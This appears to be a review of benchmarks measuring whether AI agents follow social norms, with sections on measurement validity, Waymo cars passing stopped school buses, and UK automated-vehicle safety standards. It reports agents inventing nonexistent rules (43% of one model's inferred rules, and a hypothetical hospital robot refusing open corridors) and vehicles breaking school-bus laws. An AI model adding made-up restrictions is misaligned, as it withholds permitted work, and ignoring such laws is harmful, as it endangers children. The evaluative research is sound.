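The agent replies with a list of actions from a fixed menu, such as going to an object, picking it up, speaking to someone or waiting. The simulator carries these out and shows the agent the result, for up to three rounds. Two separate checks then determine whether the agent reached the goal and whether it kept the norm. With $G_i$ and $N_i$ equal to 1 if it did so in scene $i$ and 0 if it did not, the main score over $n$ scenes is

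$$\text{joint success} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i N_i$$

The score combines the two checks because an agent can keep many norms by doing nothing.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene with three levels of guidance. At the first level, the agent got only the goal. At the second, it also got a general reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules." At the third, the specific rule, such as using the crosswalk to cross the road, replaced the reminder. The table gives the pooled results and those for Gemini 3 Pro, from which readers can calculate the average for the other two models.

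| | Goal only | General reminder | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm kept, all three models | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| Norm kept, Gemini 3 Pro | 21.6% | 43.5% | 70.4% |
| Norm kept, average of the other two | 26.3% | 44.1% | 60.5% |
| Joint success, all three models | 20.3% | 34.5% | 50.6% |
| Joint success, Gemini 3 Pro | 19.5% | 43.5% | 59.6% |
| Joint success, average of the other two | 20.7% | 30.0% | 46.1% |

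Without guidance, the agents reached the goal in 67.4% of runs but followed the norm in 24.7%. In 779 of the 1,650 runs, they broke the norm while carrying out the instructions.

### How much of the failure is a gap between knowing and doing

An agent that breaks a norm may have overlooked it, or may have been unable to keep it. Comparing compliance with and without the specific rule helps to separate the two:

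$$\text{gap} = \text{compliance with the rule stated} - \text{compliance with the goal only}$$

Across all three models, stating the rule raised compliance by 39.1 percentage points, from 24.7% to 63.8%. This was only about half the increase needed for perfect compliance. The increase varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Goal only | Specific rule | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a private bedroom | 0.7% | 71.3% | 70.6 |
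| Speak to someone in the way before taking a toy | 38.0% | 97.0% | 59.0 |
| Put the mop back after use | 0.0% | 50.0% | 50.0 |
| Join the end of the queue | 9.3% | 32.0% | 22.7 |
| Cross the road at the crosswalk | 37.3% | 38.7% | 1.4 |

The bedroom task results suggest that agents know the norm but do not apply it unprompted. The road task results do not fit this explanation, because agents that had just read the rule broke it almost as often as agents that had not. The agents may have failed to plan a route over the crossing, which would be a problem with using the picture or the action menu rather than with following social norms.

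Stating a norm can also make an agent less useful. In one task, the agent is lost and has to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. Stating the specific rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but joint success (both following the norm and completing the task) fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. Many agents avoided interrupting anyone but also failed to ask the person who was free.

Zhao and colleagues also tried describing the relevant facts to Gemini 3 Pro in words, such as the people standing in line, which raised its compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%. Giving it five entries from NormBank, the collection of norms tied to settings, raised compliance only to 24.5%. They conclude that the model has enough general knowledge of norms but has trouble connecting it to the scene.

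That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the evidence for it. Some of the descriptions revealed the norm. The bedroom task's description included the instruction "consider whether you should enter", and the mop's included the fact that it had an original storage place. Nobody separately checked whether the five NormBank entries were relevant to the scene, so they may have failed because the search program picked irrelevant ones.

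### Who decided what counts as compliance

The researchers wrote both the norms and the rules for detecting violations. Ordinary code applies most of the rules. In four tasks, GPT-4o-mini judges what the agent said, and a person who checked 240 of its outputs agreed with 238. This is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini applies the rules as written, but it does not show that other people would accept those rules.

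Some of the rules are questionable. In one task, a thirsty guest at a friend's house should ask for a drink, and picking up anything counts as a violation. A guest who asked, heard "help yourself" and took a glass of juice would fail. In the toy task, an agent passes if it says anything to the person in the way before taking the toy, even "Move!"

In another task, an agent that eats bread must wash the bowl afterwards. No model did this without guidance, and the scoring counts each unwashed bowl as a norm violation. But an episode lasts at most three rounds, and many people leave a bowl until later. Asking a panel of raters to review the recorded actions would show how many of these scored violations anyone objects to.

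### Norms that a model could not have memorised

Models are trained on a great deal of text about queues and private bedrooms. To test whether an agent can learn a norm from being around people who follow it, researchers need norms that are not in its training data. Two teams that share some members have invented such norms.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer and several other agents in a simulated café laid out as a grid. Its 50 hidden norms are deliberately arbitrary. For example, everyone may have to leave by the left door, move only on even-numbered turns, queue in a zigzag or fill the seats from left to right. The simulation lets agents break the norm, but then marks the offender with a red X that everyone can see.

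The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café pursuing its own errands and records its current belief about the norm at each step. The researchers then freeze its final belief and give it new errands, first in the same café and then in an unfamiliar place such as a library. They design these errands so that the shortest route breaks the norm. A run counts as a joint success only if the agent finishes both parts of the errand without violating the norm.

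| Joint success | Where to go | How or when to act | Queueing | Sharing space | All norms | All norms, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 100.0% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |

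Four smaller models scored at most 4%. The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly always follow a norm once it knew the norm, so most of its failures came from the learning phase. This makes the result easier to interpret than a low score on crossing the road.

The ranking of the models is less certain. Each model had only one learning phase per norm, and the three tests that followed in each place all used the same belief. With 50 learning phases, the standard error of a score near 50% could be as high as 7 points, so Claude Opus 5's 11-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may be partly due to chance.

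Nor does the study show that people are better at this than the models. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm, and the researchers report the best result for each. This gives 88%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success $p$, the chance that the best of four succeeds would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^4$$

This reaches 88% when $p$ is only about 41%. Li and colleagues say they used the human results to check that the tasks were solvable, not to estimate how well people do on average.

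### Learning from one's own mistakes and from other people's

To find out what the newcomers learned from, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well each of their written beliefs matched the true norm, on a scale from 1 to 7. Beliefs improved most after the newcomers' own violations, less after they saw someone else's, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps, then kept breaking norms without improving much.

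In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents must keep a minimum distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times, and none of them got a red X. The model dropped the rule only after it was penalized itself.

Some of the difference between the agent's responses to its own violations and to others' conduct is expected, because even a perfect learner would revise its belief more often after its own violations. Suppose the hidden norm forbids the left door, and the newcomer believes that every door is allowed. Leaving by the left door brings a penalty that disproves this belief, while seeing someone use the right door without a penalty is consistent with it. The 173 ignored moves are better evidence of a real weakness, because each contradicted what the model believed.

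The set-up may also have contributed to the weakness. The prompt described the agent's own penalties in words, while other agents' penalties appeared as marks in the picture. The agent could also look back only ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps with penalties, so it could not count 173 harmless moves unless it kept a tally in its written belief. Presenting everyone's penalties in the same way and giving the agent a longer memory would show how much of the weakness comes from the model.

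Training a small Qwen model on some norms did not help much. Its score on related norms it had not seen rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still barely revised its beliefs after watching others.

An agent can also get full marks while believing in rules that don't exist, because avoiding a permitted area only adds a few steps. When Li and colleagues split the final beliefs of Claude Opus 5 into separate rules, 43% of the rules had no basis in the true norm. In one case, the model had worked out the correct shape of the queue but also believed that agents must keep out of several areas that were open to everyone. A hospital robot with similar beliefs might refuse to use many of the corridors open to it.

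### Copying behaviour that nobody requires

A newcomer who sees two colleagues greet everyone, one of them while humming, should learn to greet people but doesn't need to hum. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can make this distinction between a norm and a personal habit.

In the test, a newcomer discusses exam questions with two other agents. The community has one of 48 writing norms, such as including a star symbol, opening with the made-up word "gramblix" or replacing "and" with "drendal". If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the other agents share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer correctly. Otherwise, they reply "No response." The norm-following score is the share of rounds in which the newcomer's message follows the norm.

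Newcomers with only a memory of earlier discussions mostly failed, even when they ran on Claude Sonnet. The researchers then added a second model that studied the discussions and edited the newcomer's messages. The average scores were 0.685 with Gemma 4 31B as the editor, 0.358 with Qwen3 8B and 0.345 with GPT-5 Nano.

The best of the four editing methods, with an average of 0.614, rewrote the message to resemble the others' messages without trying to state the norm. An agent can therefore score well without knowing which feature of a message matters. Another method wrote down a rule and then applied it, which scored 0.633 with Gemma 4 31B but only 0.119 with GPT-5 Nano and 0.059 with Qwen3 8B.

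A low score is also ambiguous. Norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, averaged 0.608, while those that required an exact count, such as using a word exactly twice, averaged 0.172. Some editors may have understood the counting norms but miscounted. Telling them the norm outright, as Li and colleagues did, would separate failures to infer the norm from failures to count.

To test for copying, Wynn and colleagues gave the other agents individual habits that had no effect on whether anyone replied. They measured over-imitation as the share of interactions in which the newcomer copied at least one habit. The methods that followed the norm best also copied the most, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. Methods that took refusals into account copied somewhat less. In one case, the editor identified the norm, which was to include a lightning bolt, but also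 concluded that every message needed a star and the words "side" and "velmish".

Copying every habit can be sensible when it has no drawback, since an unnecessary star does no harm but a missing lightning bolt means exclusion. To give copying a drawback, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly all combinations of method and model, and both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. By contrast, in the experiments that Wynn and colleagues cite, children copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a drawback.

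The drop suggests that the models kept copying, but it may also have happened because sonnets and long lists made the norm harder to spot in the examples that the editor has to learn from. The rate of copying under the word limit would be more direct evidence than the fall in the other scores.

Li and colleagues found less copying in a small test of their own. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as leaving by the same door. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. But these norms were easy for the model, and a red X marks whose move was wrong, whereas "No response" does not identify the newcomer's mistake. Indiscriminate copying may therefore be most likely when models are weaker or when sanctions are vague, as they often are among people.

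### Comparing how often agents and people punish

All of these tests have a rule that defines the right answer. A test can instead measure how often people do something and check whether an agent does it equally often. *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for punishing unfairness. In each of 60 rounds, a player divides 30 points with someone else while an observer with 10 points watches. The observer can accept the division or give up between 1 and 9 points to wipe out the divider's earnings.

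They compared 1,017 people with ten language models in the observer's role. The measure is the difference between the two rates of punishment:

$$\Delta = |\text{rate of agent} - \text{rate of humans}|$$

| Observer | Rate of punishment | Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 35.1% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.3% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 32.9% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.2% | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-235B (Thinking) | 57.9% | 22.8 |
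| Qwen3-235B (Instruct) | 82.7% | 47.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro and the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-235B have almost the same Δ, although one punished far less often than people and the other far more often. Leaving out the absolute value would distinguish the two.

A small Δ can hide a more serious problem. For example, 100 dividers might all be unfair, but 50 keep slightly more than half and 50 keep nearly everything.

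| Punished by | Slightly unfair (50) | Grossly unfair (50) | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 30 | 35% |
| Agent | 30 | 5 | 35% |

The overall rates are equal, so Δ is 0. Yet the agent mostly punishes small offences and lets the worst offenders keep their gains. Computing the difference within each group $g$, and weighting it by the group's share of the cases $w_g$, reveals the problem:

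$$\Delta_{\text{groups}} = \sum_g w_g \, |\text{rate of agent}_g - \text{rate of humans}_g|$$

In the example, this is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.1| + 0.5 × |0.1 − 0.6|, or 50 points. The real data would allow this comparison because the rounds vary in both how unfair the split is and how much punishing costs. The groups could also include fair dividers. Lei and colleagues define the rate over unfair rounds but describe the published figures as averages over all 60 rounds, some of which had an even split. An agent could therefore get closer to the human rate by punishing people who had split evenly.

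Each model was also instructed to forget that it was an AI model and to play a real participant, whose profile included age, home region, mood and social value orientation. A small Δ shows that a model can imitate how often these people punish. An agent without such a profile might punish more or less often.

### What each yardstick says about conduct elsewhere

Of these tests, the simulated homes and streets look most like the places where robots will work, but the 24.7% compliance rate depends on the mix of tasks, so it doesn't predict how often a robot will be rude. Without the mop and bowl tasks, which every unprompted run failed, the rate would be 30.2%. The researchers also used synthetic scenes and warn that their norms are not universal. Testing people in the same scenes, without mentioning norms, would show how often they put the mop back. If they often leave it out and nobody objects,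 the designers' norm is stricter than the one people actually follow.

Invented norms avoid this dispute because the program that gives the penalties defines the right answer. The scores are evidence of how well an agent can learn an unfamiliar norm, but it is hard to say how well they predict its performance in a real workplace. Real norms often have a purpose, so an agent could guess many of them from what it already knows and do better than it does in the café. Real norms could also be harder to learn, because the café has one fixed norm and penalizes every violation visibly and at once, whereas real sanctions are sparse. A delivery robot that learns mainly from its own penalties could annoy people for months before it finds out, even if it passes hundreds of pedestrians a day whose behavior it could learn from.

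Observed rates come directly from people, but they describe behavior in one game, where about 82% of the participants were from China and the average age was 24. The rates are weak evidence of an injunctive norm, because someone who accepts an unfair split may disapprove of it but not want to pay to reject it. They are even weaker as a standard for machines. Niszczota and Antoniou found that people can judge a machine's choices more harshly than a person's, so people might object to a machine that punishes humans even if it does so only as often as they would.

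## What a measure must show before its verdicts can be trusted

Social scientists often have to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology, and they test their measures before relying on them. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapted these tests for computer systems, but evaluators of AI often skip them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these, 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

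### What the score should cover

People who disagree about a robot's politeness score may disagree about how well its sensors work or about what politeness means. To distinguish these disputes, *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) separates four levels: the broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting scores. For the delivery robot in the hospital corridor, the concept might be politeness, and the definition might be that nobody has to stop or step aside for it. The instrument would be a program that tracks people's paths, and the score might be 0.8. An engineer can test whether the program loses track of people on crutches. Whether a polite robot should also say "excuse me" is a question about the definition, which patients and nurses can answer as well as engineers can.

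To check coverage, an evaluator can start from a list of what the norm involves. Francis and colleagues give eight principles for robots among people: safety, comfort, making goals easy to read, politeness, following social conventions, understanding others, taking initiative and adapting to context. For each principle, the evaluator records or simulates two runs that differ only in how well the robot follows it. If a robot that warns people before squeezing past gets the same score as one that stays silent, the score does not cover that kind of politeness. The smallest distance between robot and person fails this check, though it can still measure clearance.

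The reverse check is to change something irrelevant and see whether the score stays the same. The intrusion ratio fails this check because waiting for a lift with nobody around halves it.

Agreement with an existing measure is limited evidence that a new one is valid, because both may share a mistaken assumption. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant in the US will reoffend. It treats a new arrest as a new crime, so its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that do the same, even though some arrests are mistaken and many crimes lead to no arrest. Likewise, two responsibility measures that assume people walk at a constant velocity could agree about someone walking around a bend and both be wrong.

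### Known good and known bad behaviour

A valid score should rank behaviour that nearly everyone approves of above behaviour that nearly everyone condemns. With $n_g$ good runs and $n_b$ bad ones, the evaluator compares every good run with every bad one and computes the share of pairs in the right order:

$$A = \frac{1}{n_g n_b}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} [s_i > s_j]$$

The bracket is 1 if good run $i$ scores higher than bad run $j$, and 0 otherwise. If the good runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and the bad ones score 0.8 and 0.3, four of the six pairs are in the right order, so $A$ is 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5. The two sets of runs should otherwise be alike, because if the bad runs all happen to be fast, a score that responds only to speed will get a high $A$.

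Stopped school buses make a good test case because few people dispute the norm. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule in autumn 2025, and some measures of good driving would have given them high scores for doing so.

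Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The company designs its cars to avoid holding up buses. In August 2025, it released software that changed how the cars predict what other vehicles are about to do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then set off again while its lights were still flashing, because the software calculated that the cars were blocking the bus.

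A courtesy score that checked only whether the car made way for others would have gone up, and so would a progress score. A collision count would not have changed, because none of these cars hit anyone.

Recorded human behaviour can also be a poor standard. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and four human drivers then went past. The car asked a remote human assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant wrongly answered no. The car drove on, and a fifth human driver followed it.

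A surprise measure trained on those few minutes of traffic would rate waiting for the school bus as more surprising than passing it. Any large set of recordings will contain lapses like these, though one morning on one street doesn't show that most drivers pass stopped school buses.

### Citations as an outside check

No published study seems to link a social score to complaints or citations about deployed vehicles or robots. The school-bus inquiry gives an idea of how hard it would be to establish such a link.

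NHTSA began the inquiry on 17 October 2025, after a news report that a Waymo car had driven round a stopped bus in Atlanta while students were getting off (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

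The incident counts alone don't show whether the update failed, because the periods before and after it differ in length. Waymo dates the first known case of the fault to 22 September 2025, eight weeks before it finished the update. The new query began 50 weeks after the update. If the later incidents were spread over all 50 weeks, they could outnumber the earlier ones even if the weekly rate had fallen by 80%. If they all happened before March, the rate must have fallen by less than half. School holidays and changes in fleet size complicate both calculations. A proper comparison would need the number of stopped school buses that the cars met, which the recall report does not give.

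Citations also depend on whether a violation is seen. The bus in the January incident had cameras that film passing cars, but most robots that brush past a pedestrian are not recorded. Some incidents also have causes that a score for driving software could not predict, such as the remote assistant's wrong answer.

A cleaner test would compare software releases directly. Waymo knows which release introduced the fault and which was meant to remove it, so an evaluator with access to both could run them through the same simulated encounters with school buses. A valid measure should give a lower score to the release with the fault, which is known to have led to real citations.

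### Repeating the measurement

Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of a respected New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that much in a year, so the model was probably unreliable.

Researchers testing a social score should repeat several parts of the measurement. Showing a rater the same clip a week later measures that person's consistency, and comparing raters measures their agreement. Repeating the encounter with other pedestrians tests whether the score reflects the robot's usual behavior or one lucky run. If a neural network produces the score, its developers should also retrain it from a different random start, because two versions can fit the ratings equally well but score a new robot differently.

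Unreliable ratings make a good measure look worse than it is. Reliability, as a number, is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between runs and not noise. Let $\rho$ be the correlation that an error-free score would have with error-free ratings, and let $R_s$ and $R_h$ be the reliabilities of the score and the human ratings. The attenuation formula gives the correlation that researchers can expect to observe:

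$$r_{obs} = \rho\sqrt{R_s R_h}$$

Suppose the true correlation between the score and the ratings is 0.9, the ratings have a reliability of 0.6, and the score has no random error. The observed correlation is then 0.9 × √0.6, or about 0.70.

Averaging over several raters recovers much of the loss. If one rater has a reliability of $R$, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

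| Raters per run | Reliability of the average | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The attenuation formula can also estimate a measure's correlation with error-free ratings from its observed correlation. SN26, the learned score for robot navigation, had a correlation of 0.797 with its raters. If their ratings had a reliability of 0.7, its correlation with error-free ratings would be about 0.95. If the reliability were 0.65, it would be 0.99. A developer who guesses the reliability can make a measure look almost perfect, so developers should estimate it from repeated ratings.

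The correction deals only with random error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models as judges, treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as one of validity. If every rater watches from above and misses how alarming a fast robot feels up close, a hundred raters will agree closely on the wrong answer. Removing raters who disagree with the majority can also produce close agreement on a wrong answer.

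Small samples add uncertainty. A correlation of 0.70 from 24 runs has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.86. With 200 runs, the interval is about 0.62 to 0.76. These figures assume independent runs, so an evaluator with thousands of video frames from a few encounters should use the number of encounters as the sample size. If the same few people rated everything, the interval should also allow for the chance that other people would have rated differently.

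### Testing explanations

Anyone can check a readable formula by hand. For example, if a robot's smallest distance from a person was 0.3 metres, a reader can confirm that it came that close 12 seconds into the run. A reader can also find which rule in a ranked list decided a comparison. But a readable formula can still depend on a guess, as when responsibility shares are calculated from assumptions about what drivers wanted.

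A neural network like SN26 outputs only a number. Developers can add a program that lists which inputs mattered most, or ask a language model to write out reasons. These explanations are produced after the score and can sound sensible while being wrong about what determined it.

An evaluator can test an explanation by treating it as a prediction. Suppose the explanation is that a robot lost 0.3 points for passing too close to someone. The evaluator reruns the encounter at the same speed with the robot half a metre further away, far enough to remove the fault. If the score rises by about 0.3, the explanation was right. If it rises by only 0.02, but slowing the robot down adds 0.25, speed was the main cause.

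Over $n$ runs, with $e_i$ for the change that the explanation predicts and $\Delta_i$ for the change that occurs, the average error is

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\Delta_i - e_i|$$

The evaluator should compare this error with the error from giving every run the same explanation. For robots in crowds, "It passed too close" will often be right, so explanations tailored to each run are useful only if they are more accurate than that.

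Rerunning the whole encounter is safer than editing a single input, because an edit may create an impossible run, such as one where the robot never came within a metre of anyone but spent two seconds within 0.4 metres of someone. The network was not trained on runs like this, so its output could be almost anything.

The reasons a model writes for its verdicts also need testing. DriveCritic sometimes changed its choice when researchers swapped the order of the two paths, so the order affected those choices, whatever reasons the model gave.

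### When groups disagree

These tests of validity need an agreed answer, and sometimes there isn't one, for instance because cultures differ. Francis and colleagues point out that keeping left is no better than keeping right until people settle on one, after which a robot should follow the local convention. They also note that researchers who have studied cultural norms for robots think the subject needs more work.

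Averaging can produce a norm that nobody holds. If half the raters want a vehicle on the left of a corridor and half want it on the right, the average is the middle. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2021) asked 116 people in the US and Canada about a self-driving golf cart in a shopping mall or airport. When everyone in a corridor was walking the same way, people clearly preferred the cart on the left to in the middle, whether they imagined themselves as pedestrians or passengers.

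When the cart was stuck behind someone, those who imagined being the pedestrian most often chose to move right and let it through, while those who imagined riding in the cart most often thought it should stay behind. The groups answered slightly different questions, since pedestrians chose their own reaction and passengers chose what they expected to happen. Several in the pedestrian group said they would move because being followed made them anxious or because they might get hit. A developer who used only recorded behaviour as a measure could mistake this for willingness to make way.

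People also disagree about what counts as good driving. In workshops for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), many drivers thought most people drive carefully and competently, while many non-drivers disagreed because they felt unsafe on the road. Rural participants emphasised speed and poor visibility, and urban participants how drivers deal with pedestrians.

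An evaluator who has a score $S_g$ from each group $g$ can average them, with a weight $w_g$ for each group, or take the lowest:

$$S_{avg} = \sum_g w_g S_g, \qquad S_{min} = \min_g S_g$$

Suppose passengers give one cart 0.9 and pedestrians give it 0.4, while both give another cart 0.6. With equal weights, the first cart has the higher average (0.65 against 0.60) but the lower minimum (0.4 against 0.6). Choosing a formula means deciding whether a benefit to passengers can make up for a disadvantage to pedestrians, and more ratings will not settle that. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such choices openly as questions of values, because the mathematics can hide them from those they affect.

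People do broadly agree on some points. The Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, a British charity, describes a survey of more than 2,000 people and two workshops about a self-driving bus, which found wide support for the principle that such vehicles should not take risks to save time or money. An evaluator could fail any agent that violates a principle like this, however well it scores elsewhere.

### How good is good enough

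A validated score still needs a pass mark. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, the standard the law already applies to people. In the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government proposed setting the pass mark at this level and no higher. The consultation on this draft was due to close on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

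The department considers a careful and competent driver a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. Five human drivers passed the school bus in Austin, so a self-driving car that also passed it might look no worse than average, but a careful and competent driver would have waited.

People disagree about how high the standard should be. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the "careful and competent" standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a stricter one. Workshop participants found the phrase ambiguous and accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant better than average. They also tended to assume that a careful and competent driver would have avoided every incident they were shown, which no real driver could do. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority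 is considering a more concrete definition based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The British draft lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour, including being predictable and being considerate around pedestrians and cyclists. It sets no numerical target, for example a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department argues that early deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met one, and that collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to allow it on the road.

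Under one principle, the human data that developers use for comparison should come from similar places and circumstances, and should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and following the traffic rules. This would rule out much of the recorded driving used in measures of surprise and human-likeness. For example, it would exclude every driver who was speeding. A developer could retrain a surprise measure on the remaining drivers, but recordings do not show who was tired or looking at a phone.

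To turn such a standard into a cut-off, an evaluator could ask driving examiners to pass or fail a set of recorded drives and work out how the chance of a pass rises with the score. Someone must then decide how bad each kind of mistake is. If $C_{bad}$ is the cost of approving an unacceptable vehicle and $C_{good}$ is the cost of rejecting an acceptable one, approval is worthwhile when

$$P(\text{acceptable}) > \frac{C_{bad}}{C_{bad} + C_{good}}$$

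If wrongly approving a vehicle is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the evaluator should approve it only when the chance that it is acceptable exceeds 90%. The examiners' verdicts help estimate that chance, but the figure of nine is a judgement about how much risk the public should bear.

The vehicle should also exceed the required rate by more than chance could explain. Suppose it must behave acceptably in at least 90% of encounters. A car that does so in 93 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%, so it has not yet shown that it meets the requirement. With 930 out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 91% to 94%, which is enough to show that it does.

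For a rule as serious as stopping for school buses, 90% would be far too low. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once in 1,000 encounters, an evaluator would need about 3,000 independent encounters with no failures. Most of them would have to be run in simulation or on a test track, and the evaluator would need evidence that the car behaves the same there as it does beside a real bus.
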